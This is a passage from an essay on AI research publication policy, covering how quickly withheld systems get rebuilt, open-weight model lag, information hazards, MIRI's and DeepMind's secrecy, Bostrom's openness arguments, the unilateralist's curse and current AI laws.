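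The risk from the paper is much harder to estimate. If another company read it and used the method to train its models 1% more cheaply, AI progress would speed up slightly, but there would be no incident to investigate, and the company would probably keep the improvement secret. Monitoring forums, as OpenAI did in 2019, can't detect this. The absence of reported harm is therefore almost no evidence about acceleration, the main way publishing such a system is likely to do harm. The benefits are easier to see because people publish mathematical results and improvements to the software.

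Developers may now be able to rebuild such systems with even less effort. A developer working alone, hassenhamdi, claims to have used a group of coding agents to rebuild PACEvolve, a DeepMind successor to AlphaEvolve that had no public implementation. A program can contain all the parts named in a paper without working as well as the original, but the claim is plausible given how much code such agents now write.

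### Why Eurisko was harder to copy

Lenat's papers left out so much that others struggled for decades to reproduce his work. The people who rebuilt GPT-2 and AlphaEvolve also had incomplete papers, but they finished in months or days.

One reason is that they could borrow most of what the papers left out. The Brown students took settings from Grover. codelion didn't have to build a language model, because OpenEvolve could call existing ones. But much of Eurisko's ability came from hundreds of heuristics and concepts that Lenat had written for it, and there was nowhere else to get them.

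Another reason is that the later imitators could tell whether they had succeeded. Gokaslan and colleagues could compare their model's predictions with published figures, and anyone can check whether a set of circles fits into a square. Someone rebuilding Eurisko had only Lenat's stories about its discoveries, and couldn't know whether a disappointing result came from a mistake in the code or from lacking the help Lenat gave the original. A paper with precise benchmark results may therefore help rebuilders more than one that describes the program at greater length.

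Demand probably mattered too. Thousands of people wanted to use language models in 2019 and 2025, but few wanted a program like Eurisko after the 1980s. Secrecy doesn't explain the whole forty years between Lenat's article and the recovery of his code, since for much of that time nobody made a serious attempt.

These are only three cases, and they aren't a random sample. We know about them because the developers announced what they had built. If a laboratory never mentions a method it invented, outsiders don't know there is anything to rebuild, and the laboratory may keep its advantage for years. The short delays for GPT-2 and AlphaEvolve are evidence about withholding code after describing a system and its results, not about complete secrecy.

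### The lag in weights

Matching a leading model takes longer than copying a scaffold. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson estimated on 29 May 2026, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months that year. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted the open model as having caught up if that model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This standard is generous, and the average lag rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open model's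 score to be strictly higher.

Even six months may be too low an estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers concentrate more on the public ones, and closed laboratories don't always release their best models. The lag also varies by task. On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open models were about seven months behind. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4, but the first really capable open reasoning model came only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

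yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, got a similar figure from a different index in June 2026. The open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so being a few months behind can still mean being a good deal less capable.

This lag reflects more than the withholding of weights. Developers of open models may reach the same level as a closed model with their own methods and data, without copying it. They do have to pay for a large training run, which takes time however much they know. A method doesn't require such a run, so a laboratory that reads about a better way to organise an agent can try it the same day on models and computers it already has. Four months is therefore a poor guide to how long others will take to use a published idea, or to rebuild a withheld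 program that someone has described clearly.

If a published scaffold is dangerous only with a model as capable as today's best closed one, providers can control its use by cutting off access to their models until an open-weight model is equally capable. By Epoch AI's figures, that takes four to six months on average. After that, anyone with enough hardware can run the scaffold, and no provider can stop them.

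## Publication policies, proposed rules and the reasons given for them

Withholding code does little good if the danger lies in the idea. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. *Types of information hazards* lists several kinds he distinguished. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something, even something people already know about.

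Lenat described the idea behind Eurisko in print in 1983, so by 2009 its code was a data hazard (a risk from specific details rather than the general idea), if Eurisko was dangerous. Google published the idea behind AlphaEvolve but withheld the code, and a developer had a working version within days. Yudkowsky refused to name dangerous approaches before someone else had advocated them because he wanted to avoid an attention hazard, the risk of drawing attention to a dangerous idea. A policy that covers only code doesn't address the risks of publishing ideas or drawing attention to them.

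### MIRI's private research

MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, adopted a much broader policy. Its *2018 update* (2018) introduced "nondisclosed-by-default" research, in which most results stay inside the institute unless someone decides to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. This reverses the usual academic practice of publishing unless there is a reason not to.

The policy covered research on alignment, the problem of building AI that does what its designers intend. MIRI explained why it would keep such research secret by comparing two ideas from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound to show how large the error can be. It doesn't make computers faster, so a discovery like that would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't classify pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning.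 A good theory of alignment might resemble either one, and it is very hard to know what ideas will follow from an insight five or ten years later.

This argument is hard to refute, but it is also hard to limit, because almost any deep result might turn out to be like probability theory. MIRI said the worry would matter less if existing methods were already close to AGI, because a new theory would then have little time to influence how people build it. Most progress since 2018 has come from scaling up and refining existing methods, so the danger was probably smaller than MIRI feared. But its staff disagreed about how soon AGI would arrive, and they didn't want a policy that was safe only if it arrived soon.

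MIRI's other reasons had more to do with productivity and would favour privacy even if none of the ideas were dangerous. Researchers had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet checked. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that the discussions would stay private. Explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders also took time, and MIRI doubted that outsiders gained much from them. It compared its early work to the journals of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell had condensed the subject into a few equations.

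MIRI expected the policy to make it considerably harder to recruit people, get outside criticism and persuade donors that its work deserved support. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) describes the policy as covering its research overall, though at least one researcher later joined on the understanding that his own work would stay public by default.

In December 2020, MIRI announced that the private research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Most ambitious research fails, so secrecy may not be to blame. Without seeing the work, outsiders can't tell whether criticism would have helped. Lenat's secrecy about Eurisko left his critics in the same position.

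### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI was publishing most of its research when it released its Charter, a statement of its principles, in 2018. In it, OpenAI wrote that it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The Charter gives no criteria for deciding which results are too dangerous to publish, so it is hard to tell whether any particular decision not to publish follows from it.

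OpenAI's chief executive has since put more emphasis on access. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) says the worry about releasing GPT-2's weights was obviously misplaced in retrospect, but that it led OpenAI to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing successive systems and learning from how people use them, so that society has time to adapt to each one. He wants power over AI to be spread among many people rather than held by a few companies.

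Altman's principles cover who can use AI but not whether to publish research. A company could give billions of people access to its models while keeping every algorithm secret. That would spread the benefits widely, but the company could still cut people off. Altman also acknowledges that OpenAI may sometimes have to trade some of its users' power for more resilience against new risks.

Google DeepMind seems to have become more secretive for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting meant to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to details reproduced in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of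 AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing the papers on the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models.

Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that, according to researchers, the company held back work that made Google's models look weak and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. If so, the policy suppressed some of the results that would have been most useful for safety. A company protecting its lead will hide what is valuable to rivals, which may have little to do with what is dangerous.

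A six-month wait for the paper may slow imitators more than OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 did, because people can't start rebuilding a system until they've heard of it. The policy can't have been a general ban, since Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve and described its design the following month.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that the restrictions marked the end of an era of openness. She doubted that DeepMind would now release something like AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein shapes, so readily. Her company builds AI for scientists and benefits from other people's openness, but that doesn't make her wrong. Companies also have a selfish reason to publish, because good researchers want to build a reputation and many prefer employers who let them publish.

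### Bostrom on openness and the race to build AI

In the 2009 thread, people who worried about publication mostly feared that it would bring AGI sooner. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom treats this as one of the less important effects of openness, because a little more openness would probably change the speed of progress only modestly. He is more concerned that openness narrows the gap between competitors.

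Suppose a leading laboratory has a system that works but needs another six months to make it safe. It can take that time if it is a year ahead of its rivals, but if everyone has the same algorithms and its lead is only two months, a less careful rival will overtake it. The same problem arises if safety measures make a system slower. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, which a developer could accept only with a large lead. More competitors also raise the chance that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

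Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open* warns that openness lets "the most careless person in the world" determine the speed of research. In its story, a cautious Dr. Good works out the principles of superintelligence and postpones building one, but she puts her results online. Dr. Amoral downloads them and starts the machine. This requires a large enough computer and published plans that contain nearly everything that matters. Neither Eurisko's code nor today's scaffolds contain that much.

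The usual reply is that secrecy concentrates power. Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI* that safety researchers disagreed about openness, and that many people feared leaving a small group to create AGI and choose its values. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, argued in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible.

Bostrom agrees that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits, but he is sceptical that many AIs would keep one another in check. If developers all use the same published code, their AIs may all have the same flaw. Even AIs that differ from one another might not act in people's interests. He points out that competition among many humans did little to protect the other human species that once shared the planet.

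It is also unclear who would gain power from openness. If everyone has the same algorithms, whoever has the most computers has the advantage, which generally means rich companies and governments. But if there are already enough computers and only one insight is missing, openness helps small groups. Bostrom suggests that if each group must make every discovery itself, a group's chance of winning grows faster than its size, but if groups share every discovery except the last, it might grow only in proportion to size.

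For example, a laboratory of 1,000 people is 100 times as likely to win as a group of 10 if the chance of success is proportional to size, and 10,000 times as likely if it is proportional to the square of size. Sharing the earlier discoveries would then improve the small group's odds a hundredfold. Good algorithms have recently been worth more to people with more computers, so the first case, in which openness favours those with computers, seems closer to the present situation. If so, publishing code would spread power less than Musk hoped.

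Outside scrutiny is a stronger reason for openness. Bostrom argues that developers can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about performance, because poor performance soon becomes obvious. Outsiders might therefore improve safety more than capability. They may also be more willing to work on safety, since everyone benefits from it and no company can keep all the gains. The published logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine are a small example of what outsiders can check.

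This argument doesn't always require publishing code. A laboratory can be open about its plans, its safety methods and what its systems can do while keeping its algorithms private. Bostrom considers openness about safety methods clearly good, provided that it doesn't reveal too much else. MIRI argued for secrecy because that condition may not hold. If a theory of alignment also shows people how to build stronger AI, nobody can publish the safety part alone.

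A laboratory could also start open and close later. Anything it publishes long before AGI will probably have spread by the time AGI is near, so secrecy gains little in the early years. It would be hard to know when to stop publishing, and a laboratory in a close race might convince itself to stop too early or too late. Keeping the option to close also weakens one of the benefits of openness, because rivals can't rely on a promise to share if the laboratory may withdraw it.

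Finally, Bostrom notes that the value of speed depends on whose lives count. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so if superintelligence would prevent most deaths, a week's delay would mean about a million more deaths. By the earlier rough estimate, a lost week adds a 1 in 5,200 chance that the theory of Friendly AI won't be ready in time. If missing the deadline would kill all 8 billion people, that is about 1.5 million expected deaths. The two numbers are close, and the assumptions are too rough to tell which is larger. But both count only people alive today, and including future generations makes extinction far worse and safety much more important than speed.

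### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Security researchers often argue that attackers will find a flaw anyway, so it is better to tell defenders about it too. Participants in the 2009 thread made the same argument when they objected to "Security By Obscurity". *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether this argument applies to AI.

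Publishing flaws works well for ordinary software because a repair removes the flaw completely and automatic updates deliver it to most users. Flaws in other fields can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks with a system that had no master key, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Publication would be worse still for nuclear weapons, because a design for a uranium centrifuge helps people build bombs but doesn't help anyone protect against them.

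Shevlane and Dafoe think AI is often closer to the master key than to the software flaw, because AI misuse tends to exploit how people normally deal with one another. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. Teaching everyone to distrust familiar voices would be very hard, and a software update couldn't do it. Detecting fakes helps, but attackers can train their models to evade a detector. The developers of Grover, a text generator built to study fake news, found that articles that had already passed their detector were harder to catch afterwards.

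The Grover team published its work because it believed defenders needed to study the kind of text attackers would produce. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, thought models like GPT-2 were not dangerous and had criticised OpenAI for delaying its release. When his own team released such a model, he argued that the dangers made openness more important. He may have changed his mind, but together his two positions support publication whether or not a system is dangerous, so they don't help much in deciding which systems to publish.

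Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases. They reason from a few examples, not a count of cases. They also leave out benefits such as scientific progress and economic growth, so they don't conclude that researchers should publish less overall.

By their account, publication matters most to people who can use a result but couldn't have discovered it. People with less skill can't use it, and those with more would have found it anyway. A new scientific insight helps skilled groups most, code helps those who would struggle to write it, and weights help those who can't afford to train a model. A leading laboratory hardly needs a published scaffold for a self-improving program, so the main beneficiaries are probably start-ups, universities and moderately skilled criminals who have access to a good base model.

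Shevlane and Dafoe's main analysis covers attacks, so it leaves out runaway programs, which are accidents. In an appendix, they suggest extending the framework by replacing attackers with careless users. Their example is the Morris worm, which a graduate student meant to spread harmlessly between computers but which proved much more virulent than he expected. In such cases, the best defence may be to fix the technology itself, before or after publication.

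Researchers who publish self-improving agents can reduce accidents a good deal by turning sandboxing on by default. A careless user will probably leave the sandbox in place if it doesn't slow anything down. Sandboxing does little to prevent misuse, because a malicious user will delete it from the published code. Fixing the program after release works for small accidents but is less dependable, because an intelligence explosion might leave no time for a second version.

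Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They suggest that researchers ask what decision the whole field should make. This addresses cases where ten developers each add only slightly to what is already public. But a single group can't make the others follow its example, and if they publish anyway, it gives up the benefits of publishing without preventing any harm. The question is better suited to a conference or a government, which can set a rule for many people at once.

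### The unilateralist's curse

Even researchers who care only about the common good can publish too much if each of them decides alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that ten groups have discovered the same dangerous method, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one group releases it is

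$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%.$$

One release makes the method public, so the most optimistic group effectively makes the decision, even if the other nine judged correctly and kept quiet.

The fuller model in the paper starts from the true value of an action, $V^*$, which is negative if the action does more harm than good. Each of $N$ agents estimates $V^*$ with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If $F$ gives the probability that an error is below any particular size, then the chance that at least one agent acts on a harmful idea is

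$$P = 1 - F(-V^*)^N.$$

If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and $V^*$ is −1, a single agent acts wrongly about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50% with four agents and about 82% with ten. No agent in the model is selfish or biased towards action, so the problem comes entirely from letting the highest estimate decide whether anyone acts.

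The chance of a release depends heavily on whether the groups' errors are independent. If all ten groups rely on the same mistaken argument, they will be wrong together, and the chance stays near 10 percent. AI researchers read the same papers and often have similar training, so for them the chance is probably between 10 and 65 percent.

Bostrom and colleagues give the real example of the magazine *The Progressive*, whose staff pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it. By the late 1970s, people thought that only four governments knew the mechanism, and each had kept it secret. The staff published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy kept policy in the hands of a small elite. Bostrom and colleagues consider it perhaps too early to say whether that was a mistake. They are more confident that Thomas Austin made a mistake when he imported a few rabbits to Australia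 for hunting in 1859. Many others could have done so earlier, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

The same thing happened with GPT-2, when Leahy kept his replica private but the Brown group released theirs. Nobody found much harm from the release, so the more optimistic group may have been right in this case.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. The simplest way is to talk to the other groups, but the discussion might spread the dangerous information. A group that can't talk to the others should ask how good the release is likely to be, given that everyone else would have decided against it. In one version of the model, where the true value and the errors in estimating it vary equally, a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero. With two agents, each should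 act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four, only above 1. A group that knows several others could publish the same thing should therefore be much surer of the benefits before publishing.

Voting also works well if the groups' errors are independent. When eleven groups each have a 10 percent chance of misjudging a dangerous release as safe, and a majority must approve it, they approve it about 0.03 percent of the time. The groups would have to know about one another, though, and the minority would have to obey the vote.

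Requiring unanimous approval can block too many safe papers. Bostrom and colleagues note that the mathematics of the unilateralist's curse also applies when any member of a group can block an action, as with vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. If ten reviewers must all approve a paper, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a safe paper dangerous, they will block a safe paper 65 percent of the time. With five reviewers, the figure is 41 percent. DeepMind's reported practice of making researchers convince several colleagues could have this effect, particularly if the colleagues expect more blame for approving a harmful paper than for blocking a safe one.

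*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on LessWrong, argues that conformity would further slow progress, since people who act alone already face the disapproval of their friends, the loss of funding and sometimes punishment. The post quotes an admission by Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg that it isn't clear the effect would have been good if everyone in history had followed their principle of conformity. An earlier version of their paper noted that the principle might have required Galileo to obey the Church.

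Commenters on the post raised some good objections. One thought that acting alone had been good in the past but might suddenly stop being so, because newer technologies can have irreversible global effects, whereas Galileo's book couldn't have destroyed the world if he was wrong. Another pointed out that the curse assumes everyone is pursuing the same common good, and that Galileo and the Church were not. A third suggested a compromise, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", meaning that people should form their own opinions but consult others before doing anything important. That seems right for publishing a self-improving program, since consulting a few well-informed people takes little effort and the publisher can't take the code back.

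The curse is a reason for caution only when a release is probably harmful or the possible harm is very large. A faithful copy of Eurisko would be harmless, so the number of people who could release it hardly matters. The number matters much more for a new method that might substantially speed up a leading laboratory's research, especially if several groups have found it at about the same time.

### What laws and proposed agreements cover

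Existing rules mostly concern models and the companies that develop them. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* supports California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. In its summary, these measures emphasise transparency, public reporting about catastrophic risks and safety incidents, whistleblower protection and ways to hold developers accountable. None of these provisions limits the publication of code. They call for openness about risks and capabilities, which Bostrom favoured, but not for disclosure of algorithms.

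The California law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, so it doesn't cover a university group that only publishes a scaffold for somebody else's model. The European Union's AI Act mainly regulates general-purpose models and AI systems that people put on the market or into use. It exempts most systems released under free and open-source licences, as well as those developed solely for scientific research. A company that built a published scaffold into a medical device might have many duties under the Act, but the researchers who wrote the scaffold would usually have few or none.

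This division is reasonable while the model's provider can refuse service, but less so once an equally capable open-weight model is available. Rules based on training computation will also miss a scaffold, no matter how much it adds to what a model can do, because it needs no training.

Conferences influence what researchers publish, but they have mostly encouraged openness. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, uses a checklist to ask authors whether they have provided their code. It also asks about safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse, and gives language models, image generators and scraped datasets as examples. Someone submitting a paper about a self-improving scaffold could reasonably answer that the safeguards question doesn't apply.

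In 2025, MIRI researchers proposed a much stricter approach in a draft international agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence or makes compliance harder to verify. Such an agreement could cover a self-improving architecture even if its inventors never published it. It would also address the unilateralist's curse, since no group could go ahead merely because it was the most optimistic.

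The limits on research would be much harder to enforce than those on training. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but a new algorithm may exist only in someone's notebook. Governments would also have to define the forbidden research. A broad definition might cover harmless programs like Eurisko and a good deal of safety research, while a precise one would show people which methods the experts considered most promising. Enforcement could require close surveillance of researchers, and officials with the power to forbid research might use that power for other purposes. MIRI's researchers acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

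Governments could instead forbid only publication, which would be easier to police because publications are visible. But the leading laboratories, which have the most to gain from self-improving programs, could keep using the methods in private, and outsiders would have even less evidence of what those programs do.
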